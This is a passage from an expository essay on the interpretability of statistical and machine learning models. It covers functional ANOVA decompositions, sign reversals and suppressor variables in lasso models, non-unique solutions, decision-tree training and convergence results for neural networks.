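x₁x₂ = (1 + u₁ + u₂ + u₁u₂)/4

Now each drug has a separate effect. Changing u₁ from −1 to +1 adds half a point, apart from the interaction. The two formulas give the same score for every patient, but the change in coding raises the number of separate effects from zero to two.

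Both descriptions are correct, because they define the effect of drug A differently. In the first coding, it is the effect on a patient who does not take B, which is 0. In the second, it is the average of the effects on patients without B and with B, which are 0 and 1. A reader who sees only the words "effect of drug A" can't tell which effect the number represents.

Numerical features have the same problem, even without a change of coding. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can also be written in these two ways:

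- (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1
- −x₁ + x₂ + x₁(x₂ + 2)

The separate effect of x₁ is positive in the original, absent in the first version and negative in the second. *SCAN* (2026), which describes a method for training additive neural networks with interactions, uses the second version to show why its trained components cannot be interpreted directly.

This does not affect ordinary GAMs in the same way, because they have no interaction terms. If their features can vary freely, the only way to change the curves without changing the predictions is to add a constant to one curve and subtract it from another. Caruana and colleagues rule this out by making every term average zero over the training data. But modellers often want interactions for accuracy. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding a small number of them to a GAM, and the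 hospital models are of this type. A reader can view each interaction as a heat map, but still needs to know which effects belong on the map and which belong on the curves.

### Fixing one division

The usual solution is the functional ANOVA rule, which lets an interaction term contain only what terms with fewer features cannot express. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that enforces this rule after training without changing any prediction. The algorithm moves the average of each row and column of an interaction table into the effects of the individual features, until every row and column averages zero.

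In the drug score's table, for example, the row for patients without A is (0, 0) and the row for patients with A is (0, 1). The first column is for patients without B, and the second is for patients with B.

1. The second row averages 0.5. The algorithm moves this amount into the effect of A, which leaves (−0.5, 0.5) in that row.
2. The columns now average −0.25 and 0.25. The algorithm moves these amounts into the effect of B, which leaves the rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25).
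3. The effect of A is now 0 without the drug and 0.5 with it, for an average of 0.25. The algorithm moves this average into the constant, which leaves −0.25 and 0.25.

The result is the formula in the −1/+1 coding. An analyst who started from a model in that coding would get the same parts.

On real data, the correction can be large. Lengerich and colleagues trained a model of house prices in California that included an interaction between latitude and longitude. The most expensive property on the map of this interaction was in the Pacific Ocean until the correction fixed the problem. The correction made less difference to models trained by fitting the separate curves first and the interactions second. In one such model of deaths in intensive care, the age curve barely changed, but the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature with many interactions, changed considerably.

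The rule gives a unique answer only after someone has chosen how to weight the averages. The calculation above treats all four combinations of drugs as equally common. If only one patient in ten takes B, and does so independently of A, the separate effect of A falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though the score is unchanged. Lengerich and colleagues argue for weighting by the true distribution of the data, which is seldom known. *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the distribution in the training sample. When Lengerich and colleagues imitated COMPAS, a tool that guides bail decisions in the United States, the strength of the separate effects varied considerably with the assumed distribution. An auditor who reports such an effect should therefore also report the population used to calculate it.

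A unique division also requires enough variety in the data. For continuous features, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) constructs the division explicitly, even when the features depend on one another, provided that no combination of values within their ranges is too rare or too concentrated. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), by the same researchers, covers categories such as "takes drug A". The division is unique there if every combination can occur, but it may not be if some are missing. In that case the researchers favour the simplest division, with as few interactions as possible, but several divisions can be equally simple. If every patient takes either both drugs or neither, the extra point could belong to A, to B or partly to each, without any interaction.

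## Sparse linear models with correlated features

The two drugs coincided perfectly, but features that are only correlated can also make a model's parts hard to interpret, even in a linear model without interactions. The lasso can make such a model short enough to work through by hand, but the remaining weights can still be misleading.

### A weight that changes sign

Lipton warned that the weights of a linear model can be fragile. He gave the example, without numbers, that vaccination may be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

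This can happen in an invented population where half the people are old. Without the vaccine, 20% of old people and 4% of young people catch flu, and vaccination halves both risks. Doctors recommend the vaccine mainly to old people, so 80% of old people have had it, compared with only 20% of young people.

| | Unvaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 20% risk (10% of the population) | 10% risk (40% of the population) |
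| Young | 4% risk (40% of the population) | 2% risk (10% of the population) |

Four in five vaccinated people are old, so their average risk is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4%. Four in five unvaccinated people are young, and their average risk is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 4 = 7.2%. If vaccination is the only feature, least squares therefore gives this formula, in percentage points:

risk = 7.2 + 1.2 × vaccinated

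With a second feature for old age, it gives

risk = 4.8 − 6 × vaccinated + 12 × old

The two weights on vaccination differ only because one model leaves out age. The share of old people is 60 percentage points higher among the vaccinated, and being old adds 12 points of risk. Leaving age out therefore adds 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 to the weight, which turns −6 into +1.2.

Both weights are calculated correctly. Vaccinated people catch flu more often, by 1.2 points, and −6 is the average of a 10-point drop for the old and a 2-point drop for the young. However, the second formula predicts an impossible risk of −1.2% for the vaccinated young. Adding an interaction between age and vaccination would make all four predictions exact, but the separate weight on vaccination would then be −2, which is its effect on the young alone.

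The lasso can instead keep age and set the weight on vaccination to zero. It does so for any λ between 0.6 and 2.1 if it minimises half the mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the absolute weights. Once age is in the formula, vaccination improves the predictions too little to offset the penalty on its weight. A reader of this formula might conclude that the vaccine does nothing, although it halves everyone's risk.

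To find such reversals in real data, researchers compare each feature's weight with its slope when it is alone in the model. Richland, Kiiskinen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* for lasso models that predict traits from genetic variants, using data on 336,442 people. The model for height kept 55,038 of more than a million variants. The weight and the slope had opposite signs for 12% of the variants it kept, compared with only 0.3% in the model for body mass index.

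Reversals also occur in much smaller models. In *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression*, Chatterjee, Hastie and Tibshirani (2025) fitted a lasso to the prices of 205 cars, after removing the effect of the make. Seven of its 14 nonzero weights had changed sign. For example, cars with wider cylinders cost more on average, but the weight on cylinder width was negative.

A reversed sign can be more useful than the original, as −6 is for someone deciding whether to get vaccinated. But a reader who has only the formula cannot tell whether adding another feature would reverse the sign again.

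### A weight on a feature unrelated to the target

Chatterjee and colleagues also used the lasso to distinguish cancer patients from healthy people by 12 biomarkers. Two weights changed sign. They belonged to the biomarkers with the smallest slopes of their own, 1.8 and −0.3, but were about −6 and 6. A feature can get a large weight even when its own slope is exactly zero. Statisticians call a feature a suppressor variable if it is unrelated to the target and gets a weight because it cancels noise in another feature.

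Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give a simple example. One sensor on a person's head records a brain signal s mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

A model has to predict a signal s from two sensors. The first sensor records the signal plus an independent disturbance, so x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The difference x₁ − x₂ always equals s. If s is 3 and d is 5, the sensors read 8 and 5, and the difference is 3. The weights are 1 and −1, so the sensors look equally important, although the second one records none of the signal.

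Some neuroscientists use the weights of linear models to locate brain activity, and Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on those weights might cut in the wrong place. In another of their examples, the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. Its correlation with the target is only 0.04, against 0.83 for the informative feature, but the weighted sum of the two has a correlation of 0.92. The uninformative feature's weight is larger partly because that feature varies less. When both features are put on a common scale, its weight is a little under half the other's, which is still far from zero.

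The lasso does not reliably remove suppressors. If s and d both have variance 1, a penalty of λ = 0.1 changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −0.7. The suppressor drops out only when λ reaches 1/3. By then the weight on x₁ has shrunk to 1/3, and the mean squared error has risen from zero to more than half the variance of the target.

Haufe and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with 64 sensors. They trained logistic regressions on 100 artificial datasets and compared the weights with the true pattern of the signal across the sensors. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with the lasso penalty and 0.76 with the ridge penalty, which uses squared weights instead of absolute ones. All three methods gave large weights to a group of sensors that recorded a disturbance but no signal. These weights were so stable from one dataset to the next that they would have passed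 a significance test.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues develop this criticism further in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026). They describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model may need age to determine whether a patient's reading is unusually high. They accept that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but point out that any of the remaining ones may be a suppressor, like age in this example. Generalized additive models have the same problem. So do many post-hoc methods, including Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also notes.

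Such examples show that a feature can have a large weight without being related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that they also refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That conclusion goes too far, because x₁ − x₂ is very easy to understand for someone who knows what the two sensors record.

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that a suppressor, though unrelated to the target on its own, does depend on it once the other feature is known. We learn nothing about the signal from knowing only that the second sensor reads 5, but if we also know that the first sensor reads 8, we can work out that the signal is 3.

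### Duplicates and the choice between them

Suppose that two thermometers always give the same reading, so that x₁ = x₂ = x. The readings have mean 0 and variance 1, the target is 2x, and the lasso minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.2 times the sum of the absolute weights. If both weights are non-negative and sum to W, the quantity to minimise is

½(2 − W)² + 0.2W

This is smallest when W = 1.8. Any split of the 1.8 into two nonnegative weights works equally well, such as 1.8 and 0, 0 and 1.8, or 0.9 and 0.9. These formulas all predict 1.8x, but someone who sees the first will think that only the first thermometer matters, and someone who sees the second will think that only the second does. A pair with opposite signs, such as 2.3 and −0.5, makes the same predictions but has a larger penalty, so the lasso rules it out.

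Tibshirani (2012) generalizes this example in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, showing that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. All solutions give the same predictions on the training data and have the same sum of absolute weights, and no feature has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. By contrast, least squares without a penalty always has solutions that disagree on the sign of some feature's weight when there are more features than cases.

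Different lasso solutions can still select different features. In one of Tibshirani's examples, with five cases and ten features, one algorithm selected four features and another selected three. He gives a method for computing the lowest and highest weight each feature can have across all solutions. For the thermometers, both weights range from 0 to 1.8, so a careful modeller would report that neither is indispensable.

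If the features are continuous measurements, the solution is unique with probability one, because exact coincidences essentially never occur. Ties are a risk mainly with yes-or-no features, categories and rounded values. But even a unique solution can depend on small chance variations in the data.

Suppose the thermometers differ slightly and their readings have a correlation of 0.99 in the sample. The covariance with the target is 2.00 for the first and 1.98 for the second. With only the first thermometer in the formula, its weight is 2.00 − 0.2 = 1.8. The second thermometer's covariance with the remaining error is 1.98 − 0.99 × 1.8 = 0.198. This is just below the penalty of 0.2, so the second thermometer's weight is zero. In another sample the two covariances might be swapped, and the lasso would then keep only the second thermometer, so a one percent difference between them determines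 which feature appears in the formula.

The car-price data seem to contain a real pair of duplicate features. One engine type and one number of cylinders have the same slope, −0.652, when each is fitted alone, which suggests that they mark the same cars. The lasso gave the engine type a weight of 3.303 and the number of cylinders a weight of 0.009.

Chatterjee and colleagues also measured how much the selection varies by training the lasso on 50 random subsets of the cars and comparing the resulting models in pairs. Typically, only about 60% of the features that appeared in either model appeared in both. Different methods can disagree even more. For the cancer data, the lasso chose 12 biomarkers and a competing method chose nine. The two formulas shared only two biomarkers, although each had a cross-validation error of about 5%.

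Ridge regression avoids the arbitrary choice by penalising the sum of the squared weights. Weights of 0.9 and 0.9 have a sum of squares of 1.62, while 1.8 and 0 have 3.24, so the penalty is smaller when the thermometers share the weight equally. For exact duplicates, a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of squares gives each thermometer a weight of 0.91. For the slightly different thermometers, the same penalty gives weights of 0.96 and 0.86, and swapping the thermometers' covariances only swaps these two similar weights.

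Ridge regression does not normally set weights to exactly zero, so a model with 5,000 features keeps all 5,000. It can also make an important quantity look minor. Ten identical thermometers would each get a weight of only 0.2, although together they determine the whole prediction. The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties, and can share the weight between duplicates while still removing other features.

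Huber and colleagues add that neither penalty replaces subject-matter knowledge. When a cause and one of its consequences are highly correlated, the lasso may keep the consequence and drop the cause.

### When the lasso selects the right features

Suppose that the target really is a weighted sum of a few features plus noise, and call these features relevant. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso finds exactly these features, with the right signs, as the amount of data grows. Their answer is called the irrepresentable condition. It can be checked for each irrelevant feature as follows:

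1. Find the weights that best predict the irrelevant feature from the relevant ones.
2. Reverse the sign of each weight that belongs to a relevant feature with a negative effect on the target.
3. Add up the results. The total must lie between −1 and 1.

If every irrelevant feature meets the condition with some margin and λ grows at a suitable rate, the probability of a correct selection approaches 1 as the sample size increases. If any irrelevant feature exceeds the limit, no choice of λ makes the selection reliable, however much data there is.

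For example, let the target be x₁ + x₂, where the two features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. A third feature, x₃, is irrelevant but equals 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus noise, and also has variance 1. Its coefficients total 1.2, so the condition fails. One unit of weight on x₃ can replace 0.6 units on each of the other features, which removes 1.2 units of penalty and adds only one. With λ = 0.2 and unlimited data, the weights are about 0.71, 0.71 and 0.14, so the irrelevant feature stays in the formula.

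No pair of features in this example is correlated above 0.6, so a check for highly correlated pairs could easily miss the problem. Conversely, a near-duplicate can pass. If only x₁ is relevant and x₂ has a correlation of 0.99 with it, the total is 0.99. The lasso will select the right feature given enough data, but it may need an enormous amount because the margin is so small.

The signs matter as well. If the target were x₁ − x₂, the total for the third feature would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the lasso could exclude it. The condition is hard to check in practice because checking it requires knowing the relevant features and their signs, which the lasso is meant to find. Zhao and Yu therefore also give stricter conditions that are easier to verify.

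People usually choose the λ that gives the most accurate predictions. Zhao and Yu cite earlier work showing that the λ that gives the best estimates does not reliably select the right features, even when the features are uncorrelated.

### When the true relationship is curved

Zhao and Yu's result assumes that the true relationship is linear. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tested what happens when it is not. They took real medical records with 79 features and replaced the outcome with an artificial risk of death that depended only on age and body mass index (BMI). Age always had a linear effect on the log-odds of death. They varied the effect of BMI in 11 steps from a straight line to a U shape, in which both very thin and very heavy people were at risk.

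For each version, Lundberg and colleagues trained a logistic regression with the lasso penalty and a set of boosted trees. They measured how much the predictions depended on irrelevant features by adding up the absolute Shapley values of all features other than age and BMI. For the linear model, this total grew as the effect of BMI became more curved, and even a moderate curve was enough to bring irrelevant features into the model. The boosted trees relied on age and BMI in every version.

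The linear model needed the extra features because a straight line cannot fit a U shape. Suppose some blood value tends to be high in both very thin and very heavy people. A weight on this value raises the predicted risk at both ends of the BMI range, which a weight on BMI cannot do. Such substitutes made the linear model slightly more accurate than one with only age and BMI, but much of its weight was on features that played no part in producing the outcome.

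Lundberg and colleagues conclude that boosted trees can be more interpretable than linear models. This is true only if "interpretable" means that the features a model uses match those that produced the outcome. The boosted model had up to 1,000 trees, too many for a person to work through. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to additive formulas. A modeller who plotted the data could add the square of BMI as a feature, and a generalized additive model could fit the curve directly. The artificial outcomes contained no random noise, which probably made even weak substitutes worth including.

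### Are the weights at fault?

Defenders of linear models can reply that each of these weights exactly describes its feature's role in the computation, and that the mistake is to read the weight as a fact about the world.

This reply is enough for someone who only needs to know how the formula treats its inputs, such as a person checking whether a lender penalises certain postcodes. Even an arbitrary split of the weight between duplicates matters to that person if the duplicates ever stop matching. If the first thermometer reads ten degrees too high, the prediction rises by 18 when its weight is 1.8, by 9 when it is 0.9, and not at all when it is zero.

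*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses the same choice for Shapley values. If the thermometers have weights 1.8 and 0, one way of computing the values gives all the credit to the first. The other accounts for the correlation and splits the credit equally. Chen and colleagues argue that neither is better in general, because someone examining a credit-scoring model wants to know which features the formula uses, while a biologist looking for important genes wants to learn about the data.

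This defence, however, requires giving up Lipton's own reading of weights as strengths of association, which the weight of −1 on a suppressor does not fit. It supports only the weaker claim that each weight has a meaning within the computation. Exactness alone does not set linear models apart, because a neural network's parameters also determine exactly what it computes. The advantage of a linear model is that one weight describes its response to a feature in every case.

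A correct statement about the computation can still mislead readers about how the model treats real cases, because correlated features seldom change separately. The weight of −1 on the second sensor means the prediction falls by one if x₂ alone rises by one. But when the disturbance grows by one, both sensors rise and the prediction stays the same.

This can mislead an auditor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that a hiring model may use a protected attribute such as sex or race to remove its influence. Suppose a test score equals ability plus five points for members of group A, who had better coaching. The formula "score − 5 × member of group A" recovers ability exactly. The weight of −5 looks like discrimination against group A, but removing it would give the group an unearned five-point advantage. However, two candidates with the same score get different predictions because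 of their group, and some people would object to that. To judge the formula, the auditor needs to know how the scores came about, and the weights can't show that.

### Remedies

Chatterjee and colleagues designed uniLasso, the competing method that chose nine biomarkers in the cancer study, to prevent sign changes. It first fits a separate model for each feature. It then combines their predictions with a lasso that allows only non-negative multipliers, so a feature's final weight is either zero or has the same sign as its slope in the first step. In most of their tests, uniLasso was about as accurate as the lasso and used fewer features. Its selections were also more stable, with a typical overlap of over 80% on the car data.

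Another approach leaves the model unchanged and reports other numbers, such as the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues proposed in their 2013 paper. In its simplest form, the pattern is the covariance of each feature with the model's prediction. The table compares these methods on the three small examples, with penalties close to zero.

| Method | Vaccination, with age in the model | Suppressor x₂ | Duplicates x₁ and x₂ |
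|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | −6 | −1 | any non-negative pair that sums to 2 |
| Ridge regression | −6 | −1 | 1 and 1 |
| UniLasso | 0 | 0 | any non-negative pair that sums to 2 |
| Activation pattern | +0.3 | 0 | 2 and 2 |

UniLasso removes the suppressor, but this can make its predictions much less accurate. If the signal and the disturbance are equally strong, the best formula without x₂ is 0.5x₁, and its mean squared error is half the variance of the target instead of zero. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge this weakness with an example in which uniLasso's error is about twice the lasso's. The second feature in that example is a suppressor, because its slope on its own is exactly zero by their numbers, although they describe it as having a positive slope and a negative true weight. They propose fitting an ordinary lasso to the remaining errors, but this can bring back the sign changes.

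uniLasso cannot give vaccination the useful weight of −6. The slope of vaccination on its own is +1.2, so the method rules out a negative weight and sets the weight to zero. Chatterjee and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that, with many features, there are probably many models of similar accuracy, so a modeller may as well choose one that is sparse and easy to read. This is a reasonable way to choose a formula for prediction, but it does not make the signs a more trustworthy guide to action, because a feature's slope on its own can be misleading.

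Grouping is another option for duplicates. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) proposes scoring a set of correlated features as a single unit. This works well for the thermometers because their combined weight is the same in every solution. It is less helpful for the two sensors, whose combined contribution is the signal itself, because a group score does not show which sensor records the signal.

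Activation patterns handle both cases. In the simulations with 64 sensors, they correlated with the true pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, far better than any of the weights. But the simple covariance of each sensor with the target did equally well, and Haufe and colleagues show that the two are equivalent for least squares. An activation pattern therefore describes how each feature, taken alone, varies with the prediction, and a person cannot use it to calculate a prediction. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that newer methods called PatternGAM and PatternLocal extend the idea to nonlinear models.

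An activation pattern still does not show the effect of an action. In the flu example, the vaccine halves a person's risk, but the pattern's entry for vaccination is positive because vaccinated people are mostly old and catch flu more often.

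## Algorithmic transparency: whether the training is understood

When two thermometers always agree, the lasso has infinitely many equally good solutions, and reading the one formula that a program returned doesn't reveal the others. A person has to understand the training to know about them, and this understanding is the subject of Lipton's third sense of transparency. Lipton explains it with linear models, where people understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on unseen data. The height of the error surface at each possible setting of the weights is the training error at that setting. With two weights, the surface looks like a landscape, and training is a search for its lowest point.

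According to Lipton, a proof of this kind gives some confidence that a system will keep working when it retrains itself automatically on new data. In 2016, he wrote that deep learning offered no such confidence. Its training procedures were powerful, but nobody understood how they worked or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

### Two readings of the term

Some later authors keep Lipton's meaning. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines algorithmic transparency as understanding "the training process and dynamics of a model". *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes it as knowing how an algorithm learns a model from data and what kinds of relationship it can pick up.

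Others use the term for how a trained model gets from input to output. *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) requires that a user can clearly understand how the model produces an output for a given input. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* gives a similar definition, but then faults neural networks for their "elusive loss function", which concerns training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* also mixes the two meanings. It first describes the path from input to output, then writes "Put it differently" and discusses the error surface of a linear model.

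Lipton's reading of algorithmic transparency, which concerns training, is better than the one that concerns the path from input to output, because the latter adds nothing to simulatability. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can inspect every multiplication along that path, so even the largest network qualifies if the path only has to be open to inspection. If a person must be able to follow the path, the requirement is the same as simulatability.

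The two readings sometimes agree by coincidence. Billa and colleagues label nearest-neighbour methods and naive Bayes algorithmically transparent, and both also fit Lipton's sense of the term because training them doesn't require searching an error surface. A nearest-neighbour program trains by storing the cases, and naive Bayes mostly counts how often each feature value occurs with each label.

### Convexity

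The proofs for linear models depend on convexity. A surface is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below the surface. A bowl is convex, and so is a trough with a flat bottom.

On a convex surface, a point with no lower neighbours is as low as any point on the surface. Suppose training stopped at such a point while a lower point existed elsewhere. The straight line from the first point to the lower one would run downhill all the way, and a convex surface never lies above such a line, so the first point would have lower neighbours, which contradicts the assumption. Training that keeps moving downhill therefore cannot get stuck above the minimum.

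A convex surface can have many lowest points, as along the bottom of a level trough, or none, if it keeps falling forever while getting flatter. Convexity alone therefore doesn't guarantee a unique solution, or even that one exists. There is at most one solution if the surface is strictly convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on it passes above the surface. If there were two lowest points, the surface halfway between them would be lower still, so there can't be two.

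The squared error of a linear model is convex because each prediction is linear in the weights, and squaring the errors and adding them then gives a convex function. This reasoning no longer applies when a model multiplies weights together. For example, a network with one neuron in each of two layers and no nonlinear function predicts v × w × x. If the only training case has x = 1 and the label 1, the squared error is (1 − vw)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give an error of zero, but the point halfway between them, (0, 0), gives an error of 1, so the error is not convex. The slope is also zero at (0, 0), so gradient descent never moves if it starts there.

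### The guarantee for simple models

Least squares always has a solution, but it is unique only if no feature is a linear combination of the others and the constant. Suppose a lender's data contain salary, other income and total income. No two of these columns are duplicates, yet the following formulas give the same prediction for every applicant:

- 2 × salary + 2 × other income
- 2 × total income
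- 5 × salary + 5 × other income − 3 × total income

The error surface is a trough, and all three formulas lie along its bottom. It has this shape whenever a model has more weights than training cases. Lipton's guarantee for "previously unseen datasets" is therefore too strong for plain least squares. The surface will be convex on any new dataset, but whether the solution is unique depends on the data.

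Ridge regression removes this exception. Its penalty on the squared weights makes the surface strictly convex for any λ above zero. If X is the table of feature values, with one row per case, and y is the list of labels, the solution (leaving out the constant) is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is the table with rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix. A computer can always evaluate this formula, because adding λI makes the matrix invertible. In the lender's example, the weights approach 2/3, 2/3 and 4/3 as λ shrinks towards zero. The data do not favour these weights over the three formulas above. They win only because their sum of squares is the smallest, so the uniqueness comes from the penalty.

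For logistic regression, the error surface is convex but may have no lowest point. Suppose there are two patients, a healthy one with x = −1 and a sick one with x = 1, and the model has a single weight w. The usual training error is 2 × log(1 + e⁻ʷ). It is 0.63 at w = 1, 0.013 at w = 5 and 0.00009 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows. This happens whenever some weighted sum separates the two classes perfectly, and the weights a person reads then depend on when the program stopped.

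Breiman thought such separation does not often occur in real data, a remark Rudin quotes in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). It is more likely with many features and few cases. A hospital that retrains a model of a rare complication each month could encounter it in any month when every affected patient happened to be over 80 and no unaffected patient was.

Yet people understand this failure well. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the known result that the weights grow without limit, but their proportions approach those of the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. So people can understand a training process in detail even when it has no solution to converge to.

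| Training method | Convex? | Does a solution exist? | Is it unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | yes | always | only if no feature is a linear combination of the others |
| Ridge regression | yes | always | always |
| Lasso | yes | always | not always, for example with duplicate features |
| Logistic regression | yes | not if the classes are perfectly separable | if one exists, under the same condition as least squares |
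| Logistic regression with a ridge penalty | yes | if both classes occur in the data | yes |
| Neural network | no | not guaranteed | no |

### Training a decision tree

The usual greedy algorithm for training a decision tree always stops, and with a fixed rule for ties it always returns the same tree for the same data. But nobody can prove that it reaches the lowest possible error. Rudin points out that CART, which Breiman and his colleagues published in 1984, uses rules of thumb for splitting and pruning and does not optimise a global objective.

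The result can be far from the best tree. Suppose a staircase lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and all four positions of the switches are equally common. Testing either switch first does not help, because the lamp is on half the time whether that switch is up or down. If the time of day happens to match the state of the lamp in 52% of the training cases, the program tests the time first. With a limit of two tests per path, only one is left for the switches, and the tree does little better than guessing. The best tree within the same limit tests both switches and is always right.

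Greedy training can also be very sensitive to small changes in the data. Suppose a question about age misclassifies 20 of 100 patients and a question about blood pressure misclassifies 21. A program that picks the question with fewer errors asks about age first. Then someone corrects the label of one patient, whom the age question had appeared to classify correctly and the blood pressure question wrongly. The counts become 21 and 20, so blood pressure moves to the top of the tree. The program then works with different groups of patients at every later step, so the rest of the tree may change too. In ridge regression, by contrast, the weights change in proportion to any change in a label, so a small correction to one house price in a large dataset barely changes them.

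Programs such as GOSDT search for the best tree directly. They need an explicit score to minimize, such as one point for each percent of cases misclassified plus one point for each leaf. Trying every tree is rarely possible. With ten yes-or-no features, there are about 3.3 million ways to choose the questions for a full tree of depth three, and about 19 trillion for depth four. The programs therefore rule out large groups of trees at once. Suppose the best tree so far has 10% errors and five leaves, for a score of 15. A partly built tree whose four finished leaves already misclassify 12% of the cases will score at least 16, so the program can skip every tree that contains those leaves.

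Rudin writes that such programs now find accurate sparse trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. In the tests by Billa and colleagues, GOSDT produced much smaller but slightly less accurate trees than ordinary training, and took about 100 times as long.

A proof that a tree is optimal has limits. GOSDT searches over yes-or-no questions, so a measurement such as age has to be turned into questions beforehand. If "over 57?" is not on the list, the search can't use it. There can also be more than one optimal tree. The two equivalent trees for the lender who approves anyone with a home or a steady job have equal scores, because both have three leaves and make no errors. An exact search is also still sensitive to small changes in the data, because when two trees have almost the same score, correcting one label can change which of them is best.

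### Many models that fit about equally well

Near-ties of this kind are common. Breiman observed that a dataset often admits many different models with about the same error, and he named this the Rashomon effect after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Rudin retells how Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), found that all the models he fitted with between 27 and 36 characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. Researchers have since written programs that list every good sparse tree for a dataset.

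Even when training has a unique solution, many other models can fit almost as well. Suppose two exam marks, each with variance 1, have a correlation of 0.99, and the quantity to predict is their sum plus noise of variance 1. With unlimited data, least squares has exactly one solution.

| Weight on first mark | Weight on second mark | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.02 |
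| 0 | 2 | 1.02 |

The proof of uniqueness is correct, but an analyst who used either of the other formulas would get a mean squared error only 2% higher. With a few hundred students, any of the three could easily have the lowest error on a test sample by chance.

Uniqueness makes a result reproducible. Two analysts who use the same data, error measure and λ will get the same ridge weights, and an auditor can check that they did. But a different λ, error measure or sample gives another unique solution, in which different features may matter. Uniqueness therefore doesn't mean that the data rule out other models.

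Breiman used this argument against statisticians who fitted a single model and read it as a description of nature. Rudin argues more optimistically that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple, so a modeller can often choose a readable one with little loss of accuracy. She attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes and expects less of it in tasks such as image recognition, where the same picture always has the same correct label. She recommends measuring the importance of features across many good models, fitted to many resampled versions of the data. For that purpose, a list of the good models is more useful than a proof that one of them is slightly better than the rest.

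### Neural networks in 2025 and 2026

Lipton's remarks about deep learning are now partly out of date. In the past two years, researchers have proved that training succeeds for much broader classes of networks than before, but the proofs assume conditions that often do not hold in practice.

*Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) proves that training error almost always falls exponentially in over-parametrised networks, which have many parameters relative to the amount of data. The proof assumes gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) covers training with ordinary steps and includes multi-layer transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. It shows that training from almost every starting point gets close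 to a point where the error surface is level, and that every level point is a global minimum, with exceptions that have probability zero.

The two-weight network shows why the word "almost" is needed. If training starts with v = −w and takes small steps, both weights shrink towards zero and the error never falls below 1. But these starting points form a line in the plane, so a randomly chosen start has zero probability of lying on it.

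Wang's theorem assumes squared error and one very wide layer, with more hidden units than the number of training examples multiplied by the number of values in each output. With a million examples and 1,000 output values, the layer would need more than a billion units, whereas the layers of large language models typically have tens of thousands. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of progress, so training may become slower and slower.

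Two other papers study transformers of infinite size. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that training reaches a global minimum if the error is small enough at the start and a further mathematical condition holds. *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (2026) proves global convergence, but the proof relies on convexity and does not extend to deep transformers. The only known guarantees for deep transformers in this setting depend on a favourable start.

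None of these theorems guarantees a unique solution. The weights cannot be unique anyway, because swapping two hidden neurons, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. A network with three hidden neurons in one layer has six such arrangements. This ambiguity is harmless, but training can also lead to different functions. Simon and colleagues explain that the scale of the output can determine what a network learns. The hidden neurons hardly change during training if the scale is large, but adapt to patterns in the data if it is small.

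Fan and colleagues were right that deep networks have no unique solution. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* called their error surfaces opaque, but in one special case people understand the training as well as they understand linear regression. When a network is so wide that its weights barely change during training, its output is almost a linear function of them. With squared error and small steps, training then leads to a form of ridge regression with a known solution. Simon and colleagues note that the hidden neurons of such a network learn nothing, so this case is a poor description of most networks in use.

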